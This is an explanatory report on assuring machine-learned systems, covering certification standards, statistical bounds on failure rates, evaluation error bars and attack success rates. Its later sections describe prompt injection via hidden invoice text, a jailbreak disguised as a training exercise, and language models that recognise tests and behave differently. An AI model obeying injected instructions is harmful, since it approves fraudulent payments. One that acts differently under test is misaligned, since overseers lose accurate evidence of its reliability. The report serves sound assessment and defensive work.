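# Treating machine-learned systems as stochastic software: assurance of performance and vulnerability over time

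## What software assurance is, and what changes when software is learned from data

Software assurance is the practice of producing justified confidence that software works as intended and is free of exploitable flaws. The evidence consists of written requirements, code reviews, test results, a record of known security flaws and their repairs, and sometimes a mathematical proof. Makers of aircraft, trains and cars must show regulators or customers this kind of evidence before a product enters service.

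A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from a model fitted to data, not from rules written by a programmer. Examples include chatbots and the object detectors in self-driving cars. Such a system handles most inputs correctly and fails on the rest, and nobody can list the failures in advance. Stochastic software here means software whose correctness is stated and tested as a probability, even if it always gives the same output for the same input.

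The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls assurance for learned components "learning assurance". Its official definition, which Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, covers all planned and systematic actions that substantiate, "at an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and cope with new and disturbed inputs. Ordinary software, such as a sorting routine, has no specified level of performance in this sense, because any failure to sort a list correctly is a bug.

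### Evidence for a program that someone wrote

Suppose a program pays an invoice if the supplier is on the approved list, the amount equals the purchase order, and nobody has paid that order before. This rule is a complete requirement because it determines the right answer for every possible invoice record. A reviewer can match each of the program's dozen lines of code to a clause of the rule. A tester needs only a few cases, since the code treats all amounts below the order alike. One test a cent under, one at the exact amount and one a cent over stand in for millions of others. With more effort, an engineer can prove that the program never pays the same order twice.

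Security work follows the same pattern. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to break a stated security property of a system. Suppose a supplier name with odd characters wrongly passes the check against the approved list. A programmer finds and fixes the faulty line and ships a patch, and the flaw may get an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

Aviation standards follow this logic. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of flight control on a large airliner, which regulators do not allow to fail more than once in a billion hours. No one can test software for that long, so the standards assign each piece of software a level based on how bad its failure would be, and the level determines how strictly engineers must work. The standards assume that stricter rules leave fewer faults in the software.

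### The same evidence for a model fitted to data

Now suppose the company trains a very small model to check whether a photographed invoice carries an authorising signature. The model and its numbers are invented. Each photograph has 10,000 grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "signed" if the total is above zero. Training on photographs labelled by clerks has set every weight to either +0.01 or −0.01.

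When software is learned from data, the first thing lost is a complete written requirement. For the signature model, it is unclear whether initials or a rubber stamp count as a signature. Delseny and colleagues found the same problem with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary gives "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing the word with "person" leads to "human", and further definitions never reach anything a camera can measure. The nearest thing to a full specification for the signature model is its set of labelled photographs. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, treat training data as an encoding of the requirements, which makes a wrongly labelled photograph a faulty requirement. Delseny and colleagues want the dataset to meet the quality rules that apply to any specification.

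Code review works no better, because a reviewer who opens the signature model finds 10,000 numbers of equal size, none of which corresponds to a clause about signatures. Networks in real products have billions of numbers. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study of American military software, concludes that design and code reviews may therefore yield little evidence about whether a learned component is safe or reliable.

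Testing still works, but each test provides less evidence. Testers of critical software usually measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can reach 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The signature model likewise performs all its 10,000 multiplications on every photograph.

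A passed test also gives little evidence about nearby inputs. Suppose the model correctly reports "signed" on a test photograph with a total of +0.5. An attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, one hundredth of the range from black to white, in whichever direction lowers the total. Each pixel lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.01, so 10,000 pixels lower it by 1, to −0.5, and the answer flips. A person would see no difference between the two pictures. Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.01, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. A tester who adds random noise to the test photographs could therefore see no change in the model's answers and miss the attack. The National Academies committee describes the same sensitivity in deep neural networks and adds that an input crafted to fool one network often fools others trained by different people on different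 data.

For the signature model, it is easy to prove that small pixel changes cannot alter the answer on this photograph. If each pixel shifts by at most *e*, the total moves by at most 100*e*, so no shift below 0.005 can change the answer. This does not prove that the answer is right, because no one has a formal definition of "signed" to prove it against. Researchers have proved properties of this kind for particular deep networks, though the committee notes that the methods are difficult to scale to large ones.

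Developers can respond to a security flaw in a learned system by adding crafted inputs to the training data and retraining, since there is no faulty line of code to change. This reduces the weakness but is not guaranteed to remove it. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA warned that no commonly recognised protection had proved effective in all cases, and that the protection of a learned system may weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology.

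### Where chance comes in

Chance can enter through the inputs, through training, or through the output, and an assessor has to deal with each in its own way.

The signature model contains no randomness at all when it runs. The same photograph gives the same answer every time. It is nevertheless wrong on some photographs, and which photographs will arrive next month is uncertain. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use, and the failure probability is the chance of an unacceptable result on one input drawn from that actual use. In symbols:

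p = Σ D(x) · q(x)

Here D(x) is the share of use that input x makes up, q(x) is the chance of an unacceptable result on that input, and the sum runs over all inputs. For a fixed, deterministic model, q(x) is either 0 or 1, and p is the share of use that falls on inputs the model gets wrong. Because p can still lie between 0 and 1, a deterministic model counts as stochastic software.

Engineers describe machine-learned software in ways that sound contradictory, but they disagree mostly about words. Delseny and colleagues call machine-learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", while Bezzecchi and colleagues say that their outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide deck from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Rerunning a frozen model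 on the same input gives the same result, but doesn't show how often the model will fail next month. Classifying a model as correct or incorrect makes sense only after someone has decided what error rate counts as correct.

Training adds another kind of chance. It usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and the examples are only a sample of what the system will meet. The training algorithm may also settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best available. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce models that fail on different inputs, even if their overall failure rates match. A test result applies only to the model tested, so if the company retrains the signature model overnight, yesterday's results are evidence about a model it no longer uses.

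Chatbots are the most familiar example of output randomness. A language model, trained to continue text, computes a probability for each possible next word fragment, and the software around it usually draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. Operators can have the software always take the most probable fragment, but some variation may remain because computers round numbers. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, and 0.6 if the last two are. Servers split long sums across processors and process different users' requests together, so the order of addition can change from one moment to the next. When two fragments are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may then differ. Delseny and colleagues listed floating-point effects among their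 concerns but did not study them, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn of subtle discrepancies when a model moves from the machines that trained it to an aircraft's computer.

Two systems with the same failure probability can differ in their vulnerability to repeated attacks, depending on whether they fail deterministically or at random. For example, two payment systems might each have a failure probability of 0.001. The first is deterministic and always errs on the same thousandth of invoices. The second has an independent 0.001 chance of erring each time it processes an invoice. If a fraudster submits the same bad invoice 100 times, the deterministic system gives the same answer every time, while the random system has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of accepting it at least once.

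### The argument for probabilistic assessment

The 2021 white paper came from a working group in Toulouse that included certification specialists from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railways and other firms. It covers only models whose training ends before they enter service, and it excludes cybersecurity. Its argument depends on how safety standards classify errors. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, distinguishes random hardware errors, which follow a probability distribution, from systematic errors, which have a definite cause that only a change of design or process can remove. The standard addresses both kinds of error for hardware, but only systematic errors for software.

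Delseny and colleagues argued that a learned component has both systematic errors, which come from wrong assumptions in the learning method, and random errors, which come from chance in which examples ended up in the training set. They concluded that ISO 26262 and the aviation standards ARP4754A (for aircraft systems) and DO-178C (for aircraft software) did not properly address these errors, and that a model's specification should include its acceptable error rate, as a hardware part's does.

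They also converted such an error rate into failures per hour of driving. A detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 would fail 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it has to recognise an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it has to recognise one an hour. If a model's error rate is far above the acceptable risk, more careful engineering of the model is irrelevant, and an independent part of the system has to catch the errors. If the rate is far below the acceptable risk, the existing standards are enough.

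Ordinary programs also fail on some share of their inputs, but a known failure in an ordinary program is a bug that someone is expected to fix, while in a learned system it may be one of the errors that everyone has agreed to accept. The white paper also uses "random" loosely, since a frozen model repeats its mistakes. Its practical conclusion still holds, because a specification that tolerates errors needs a numerical limit. The group could not determine how to establish that limit. The theoretical guarantee it examined would have required about 10¹⁵ training examples for a typical deep network.

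### What newer standards have changed

Standards for road vehicles have gone furthest in adapting assurance to machine learning. *Road vehicles* (2024), the International Organization for Standardization's specification ISO/PAS 8800, covers the risk from "output insufficiencies" of AI elements as well as systematic and random hardware errors. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example of a requirement under the specification. The safety analysis starts with a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. It combines this with the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement that the model correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. A 5% miss rate would be alarming if the car had only one frame in which to detect each sign, but it has many. The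 extra frames help less if misses come in runs, as they may when a sign is half-hidden and consecutive frames look much alike.

Aviation does not yet have an equivalent standard. The joint draft from SAE International and EUROCAE, ED-324/ARP6983, drew about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot. In August 2025 the two organisations were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Under the 2025 plan, the first issue will cover only models that stop learning before deployment, and will exclude information security and the two most critical classes of function. The drafters have come to agree with the white paper's main point, since their slides equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

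Regulators have gone ahead without it. EASA proposed its first detailed AI specifications in November 2025 and closed comments in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on the evidence needed for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a function the company chose because a failure would have little effect.

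The National Academies committee took a more conservative line on defence software. It found that assurance practices for human-authored software also apply to software with learned parts. It gave no specific advice on how to use machine learning, because the technology was moving too fast, and asked the Pentagon to sponsor a further study. The finding seems to conflict with the committee's own account of how little a code review reveals. The two are consistent if "apply" means "remain necessary", because someone still has to review the ordinary code around the model, control its versions and test the whole system. The finding would contradict the evidence in the same chapter if it meant that those practices are enough.

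### An invented invoice assistant

In this invented example, a company uses a language model to read supplier invoices, compare them with purchase orders and approve payments. The company handles 10,000 invoices a month, and the vendor claims a wrong-approval rate of at most 0.1% of all invoices received, which would mean no more than ten wrong approvals in an average month.

Whether the claim is true depends on the operational profile as much as on the model. Suppose the assistant wrongly approves 0.01% of invoices that arrive as digital files and 2% of those that arrive as photographs. If photographs make up 1% of invoices, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 2%, or about 0.03%, which amounts to three wrong approvals a month. In a simple case of drift, a new group of small suppliers raises the share of photographs to 10%, and the rate rises to about 0.21%, or 21 wrong approvals a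 month, although the model has not changed.

The assistant also reads text that outsiders write. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content a language model reads. A dishonest supplier could add white text on a white background to an invoice, stating that the finance department has already cleared it and that the assistant should approve it. The model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's text together and may follow either. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) reports that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, lists indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives through a document, among the risks specific to AI. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail, and it typically comes from the user. For instance, an employee could get the assistant to approve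 a payment above the approval limit by presenting the request as a training exercise.

The vendor's 0.1% offers no protection against either, because an attacker chooses the input and does not draw it from the operational profile. Suppose five of the month's 10,000 invoices carry hidden instructions, with amounts set by the attacker, and all five are approved. They add 0.05 percentage points to the wrong-approval rate. If honest invoices add another 0.03, the total is 0.08%, and the vendor's claim is still true even though every attack succeeded.

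## Estimating how often a learned system fails

The vendor of the hypothetical invoice assistant claims that it wrongly approves at most 0.1% of invoices. The company can test this claim by drawing a random sample of the invoices it receives, running them through the assistant and having a clerk judge every result. Attackers choose their inputs, so the measured error rate will apply only to honest invoices.

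### The bound from a clean run

If the assistant fails on a randomly drawn invoice with probability p, it handles n independent invoices without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, it would get through 1,000 invoices without a failure 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that p is below 0.1%. For 2,995 invoices the chance is just under 5%, and it is smaller still if p is higher. After 2,995 invoices without a failure, the tester can therefore state, at 95% confidence, that p is at most 0.1%.

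The general bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests, so supporting a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956 invoices without a failure.

The 95% describes the test procedure, which would pass at most one in twenty systems that break the limit. It does not mean that the assistant has a 95% probability of meeting the claim. If every assistant on the market had a failure probability of 0.2%, a few would pass by luck, and all of those would still break the limit.

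When failures occur, the tester needs the chance of seeing k failures or fewer, which comes from adding up terms of the binomial formula:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. The upper bound is the value of p at which this total chance drops to 5%.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound after 2,995 tests | Tests needed to support 0.1% |
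|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,294 |

The company has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 4,742. An assistant with a failure probability of exactly 0.1% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the vendor repairs the assistant after a failure, the company has to restart the count, because the earlier results belong to a different system.

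A strict test also rejects some good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.03%, about a third of the claimed rate, has only a 41% chance of processing 2,995 invoices without a failure. Allowing one or two failures gives such a system a better chance of passing, but requires checking more invoices.

### Rates too low to test

Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating a very low failure rate takes a great deal of testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates the testing time for a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for about ten billion hours between failures. A laboratory testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

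Some engineers hoped to extrapolate a program's failure rate from its repair history, since the rate drops as they remove bugs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

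*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early and get fixed. The remaining ones are rare, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less.

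Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. In their example, a system that receives one input a day in service but takes a tenth of a second per test needs 1.3 years of testing instead of over a million. They set such systems aside because flight computers handle ten or more inputs a second. The invoice assistant fits the exception much better, but someone still has to judge the results. If a clerk needs two minutes per invoice, supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 100 hours, and below 0.01% about 1,000. A claim of less than one in a million would take 100,000 hours, which is longer than a clerk's working life.

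According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. They cited British guidance for nuclear plants under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free tests can support that figure. Similarly, the invoice company could require a second signature on large payments and accept a higher failure rate from the assistant.

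### What prior evidence and experience add

Testing is rarely the only evidence. The vendor may have built similar assistants before, and other customers may already use this one. In Bayesian estimation, the assessor uses such knowledge to choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini described the prior with two numbers, a and b, which act roughly like a failures already seen in b hours of use. After t₀ further hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

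R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

For an assessor who starts out knowing nothing, this reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. If we count invoices instead of hours, an assistant that has passed 2,995 tests has about a 23% chance of getting through next month's 10,000 invoices without a wrong approval.

A strong prior improves these odds, but the assessor has to justify it. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must already believe, before testing starts, that the median is a million hours. A good record of earlier products gives limited support. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes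 out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product falls short, even if it is comparable to the others.

Combining two independently built versions of a system helps less than it would if their failures were independent, because the inputs one version fails on tend to be difficult for the other too. An invoice too blurred for one model, for example, will often be too blurred for a second. If failures were independent, two versions that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would fail together once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini pointed to experiments in which the gain was much smaller.

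Conservative Bayesian inference deals with the difficulty of justifying a complete prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the procedure: the assessor states only what the evidence supports, updates every prior consistent with it, and reports the worst result. For instance, the vendor's record might justify 80% confidence that p is at most 0.01%, and nothing more. The worst prior that fits puts the 80% exactly at 0.01% and the other 20% just above the claimed limit of 0.1%, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After n tests without a failure, the company's confidence that p is at most 0.1% is:

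0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

Confidence reaches 95% after 1,731 tests, over 1,200 fewer than the plain bound requires. If the record justified only 50% confidence at the start, the company would need 3,270 tests. That is more than the plain bound requires, but the result is a probability about this particular assistant.

All these calculations assume independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that a long run of successes can lower conservative confidence when prior evidence is weak. In the invoice example, suppose the 20% stands for an assistant just over the limit whose results all repeat the first one, perhaps because the test invoices are near-copies. If it passes the first invoice it passes all 30,000, so it has a 99.9% chance of a clean run. A good assistant with independent results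 and a failure probability of 0.01% has only a 5% chance. A clean run would therefore reduce confidence in the assistant from 80% to 17%. This case is extreme, but a company that tests on thousands of invoices from one supplier is closer to it than one that draws from all its suppliers.

Operating experience can eventually support figures that testing before release can't. Littlewood and Strigini cited the Bell telephone switches, which were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. Such records accumulate only after people have started to rely on the system. The invoice company processes 30,000 invoices in three months, enough to support a failure rate of 0.01% if none goes wrong and the assistant doesn't change. But somebody has to check the invoices, because a supplier who is paid twice may not report it.

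### Dividing the inputs into cells

A random sample contains few examples of rare kinds of input, so it gives only a loose bound on how often the system fails on them. If photographs make up 1% of invoices, a sample of 2,995 contains about 30 of them. If the system handles all 30 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for photographs is still 9.5%, which matters if more suppliers start sending them. The company can instead test each kind of input separately and weight each result by that kind's share of use.

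Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, applied this idea to image classifiers on a much finer scale. Their formula is:

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λ is the failure probability of the whole model, λᵢ is the failure rate inside cell i, and Opᵢ is the share of use that falls in that cell. The earlier calculation for digital and photographed invoices was the same sum with two cells. The finer version relies on the observation that images with different correct labels are never very close together. The correct label for one image therefore also applies to all its near neighbours, so a tester can generate thousands of test cases around it without more labelling.

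The method has four steps. Dong and colleagues demonstrated it on a task set by Siemens Mobility, a railway company. In the task, a model sorts points in a square into two classes.

1. **Choose the cells.** A cell must be small enough that everything in it has the same correct label. The closest points with different labels suggested a limit of 0.004013, so the researchers used cells 0.004 wide, 62,500 in all. New data could reveal a closer pair and make the cells too large.
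2. **Estimate each cell's share of use.** The researchers placed a smooth bump over every collected data point and added the bumps together, so cells near many points received more weight. This assumes that the data mirror real use. Training sets often don't, because developers collect similar numbers of each class.
3. **Estimate each cell's failure rate.** The tester runs the model on random points in the cell and counts the wrong answers. A cell with conflicting labels counts as failing always. A cell with no data takes whichever label the model itself gives most often.
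4. **Add up.** The weighted sum gives λ, and the uncertainties in the cell estimates combine into an upper bound. This step assumes that those estimates are independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify.

The estimated failure probability for the Siemens task was 0.49%, but the model got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong. On another artificial dataset, with sparser data, the estimate was 0.83% and the test error 8%. If the test data mirror real use, the test error already estimates the failure probability directly, so these large gaps need explaining. The rule for empty cells may be part of the reason, since it gives a model a failure rate of zero in an empty cell where the model is always wrong. The published upper bound for the Siemens task is also doubtful. It is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, but the published formula and variance give nearly 0.9%. The published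 bound is right only if the column labelled as variances holds standard deviations.

Photographs have too many pixels for a complete grid of cells, so Dong and colleagues compressed each image to between 8 and 16 numbers, estimated the operational profile in that smaller space, and tested a sample of neighbourhoods around known images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a model trained in the usual way had a test error of 8.5% and an estimated failure probability of 31.5%. A model trained on deliberately altered images had a higher test error, 16.3%, but a lower estimated failure probability, 9.7%.

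Which of the two models is more reliable depends on the images they will be used on. The method assumes that all images within a neighbourhood are equally likely, so mistakes on random pixel noise raise the ordinary model's estimated failure rate. Real photographs differ more in lighting and angle than in pixel noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ordinary model's estimated failure rate was 0.047%, about one-fiftieth of its test error. The neighbourhoods covered the whole dataset, including the 60,000 images used to train the model.

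Dong and colleagues also tried the method on object detectors for two robots. Training on altered images lowered the estimated failure probability for a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise pipes, gas tanks and four other objects. For a real ground vehicle reading five traffic signs, the same training cut average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 0.99 to 0.80, and the researchers warned that it could make the detector less reliable. They were best able to check their method on a medical tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The tool has only 11 inputs, so they could compare their estimate with 100,000 random samples, and the two agreed.

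### New prompts and repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester can collect more results by running each prompt again. Suppose a company tests an assistant on 100 invoices, runs each one 30 times, and finds no errors. The 100 different invoices support an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, however often the company repeats them. The 3,000 results would support a bound of about 0.1% only if each came from a different invoice. If the assistant always errs on the same 0.1% of invoices, there is a 90% chance that the 100 test invoices include none of them, in which case it passes all 3,000 runs.

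Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expressed the general point as a formula. Suppose a test has n prompts and K runs of each. The variance of the average score is:

(V_between + V_within / K) / n

V_between measures how much the expected score differs from one prompt to another, and V_within measures how much the score varies between runs of a single prompt. Running each prompt more than once reduces only V_within's contribution to the variance of the mean score. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per prompt reduce that variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

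If the total number of runs is fixed at N, then n equals N/K and the variance becomes (K · V_between + V_within)/N, which is smallest when K is 1. In Miller's example, running each prompt six times gives 2.7 times the variance of using the same total number of runs with a new prompt for each. Repeating prompts makes sense when new ones are scarce or expensive to label, or when the company wants to know whether a particular failure is intermittent.

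Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable next word, unless the system will run that way in use. The setting changes the model's behaviour, and in one of his examples it triples the variance between prompts, which repeating each prompt cannot reduce.

When two models are compared on the same questions, much of the variation between questions cancels out, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in such comparisons the noise between runs usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. A company choosing between two assistants can therefore gain a lot from running each question several times, but the variation between questions does not cancel when it estimates a single assistant's failure probability.

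New prompts can also be too similar to count as independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that treating the questions as independent made the error bar three times too narrow, so they carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Reworded questions are not independent either, so *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) groups variants of a maths question under their common template. Invoices from one supplier form a similar group because they share a layout and wording.

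The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, a statistical framework for such evaluations, in February 2026. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the score expected on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs can measure benchmark accuracy precisely, but generalized accuracy remains uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The invoice company needs to estimate generalized accuracy because next month's invoices will be new.

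NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each language model. They give narrower error bars but require extra assumptions about how difficulty varies. They can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, their answers to the same question were more consistent, while scores differed more between questions, so repeats would add less there. A mixed model is less useful for a system that almost never fails, because a run without failures contains no information about which prompts are hard. Counting independent prompts and applying the 3/n rule is then safer.

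### When the assumptions do not hold

A general-purpose model has no settled operational profile. One customer uses it for invoices, another for poetry or medical questions, and its failure probability is different for each. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about operating systems, whose reliability varied greatly from site to site, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Error bars don't solve this problem, because Miller's formulas treat the questions as a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, and benchmark writers seldom draw their questions from anyone's actual use.

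The mix of inputs can change an estimated failure rate by far more than its error bar. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) tested language models on the same question-answering task in several languages, with five answers per question. The variation between languages was ten times the variation within a language for one model and fifteen times for another. A company with mostly Greek invoices would learn very little from an average over languages. No single failure probability holds for all customers, so a vendor can help by publishing separate results for each language and type of document, which customers can then weight by their own shares of each.

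The judge of correctness also makes mistakes. Suppose the clerk, or a second language model in the clerk's place, notices only 80% of wrong approvals. Then 2,995 invoices without a reported failure support a failure rate of at most 0.125%, and supporting 0.1% takes 3,744. The company can measure how many errors the judge misses by planting known ones, but it needs a fair number of them. A judge that catches all of 20 planted errors could still miss up to 14% of errors, at 95% confidence. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. If the judge is a model similar to the assistant, it may overlook the very errors that the assistant makes, for the same reason that two versions of a program fail on the same difficult inputs.

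False alarms are easier to handle. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of correct results would produce about 15 alarms in 2,995 invoices, and a person can review those. Reviewing only the alarms would not find the errors that the judge missed.

If test questions leaked into a model's training data, the model may answer them from memory without being able to handle new cases. NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The invoice company can get similar protection by testing on invoices that arrived after the vendor finished training the model.

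Some language models can recognise a test and may behave differently when they do, which would violate the 3/n rule's assumption that the failure probability is the same in the test and in use. Invented supplier names, round amounts or a standard test format could all reveal that an invoice is a test. If the assistant recognises 90% of the test invoices and makes no mistakes on those, but behaves normally on the rest, only about 300 of the 2,995 results are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, more tests of the same kind provide no further evidence about how often it fails in use.

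The company can't correct for this with a formula unless it knows how many tests the model recognised and how its behaviour changed. It can make recognition harder by running the assistant on live invoices, which contain no signs of a test, while clerks continue to make the actual decisions. The setting may still differ from normal use, for example if the assistant has no access to the payment system during the trial. The company should therefore give it the same instructions and apparent tools as in normal use, and hold back the payments at a point the model cannot see.

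## Measuring vulnerability: attack success rates and proven bounds

The invoice assistant's failure probability applies to invoices that aren't meant to fool it. To learn how it handles a dishonest supplier, the company has to attack it, or hire someone to, and count how often the attacks work. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their goal, for a stated attacker, number of tries and way of judging success.

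An attack success rate can't be interpreted without knowing which attacks were used and how many attempts were allowed. In a public prompt injection competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate among 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). On a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

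### The attacker, the goal and the judge

The 464 competitors attacked AI agents, language models that can use tools, for example to send email or edit code. In each of the 41 scenarios, the agent had an ordinary task, and the attacker could write part of one document or web page that the agent would read. The attacker saw the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to cause, but had only one turn to cause it.

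Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because real attackers seldom know as much as the participants did. The claim is reasonable given what the participants knew, but it doesn't account for skill. The rates average over all participants, and a few skilled ones had an outsized influence on the results. An expert would probably succeed more often than the average participant.

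The attack success rate also depends on how the attacker's goal is defined. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. That definition suits a user who reads the reply and can still step in. But if the invoice company pays before anyone reads the assistant's summary, it loses just as much to an attack the summary reveals as to a hidden one, and the competition would have scored the revealed attack as a failure.

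The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The competitors made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, so the success rate is 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. The second figure is higher because competitors saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit.

Real attackers can often continue a conversation after a refusal. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models for Cisco, once with single messages and once with conversations of several turns. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives some of the results:

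| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 does better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single messages but worse over several turns. Nova Micro has the table's highest attack success rate on single messages but ranks third over several turns. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, so the record should also include the configuration.

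Finally, someone or something has to decide whether each attack worked. The research organisation FAR.AI uses three automated checks together, and Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If f is the false-alarm rate and m the share of successes missed, a tester can correct a measured rate:

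true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

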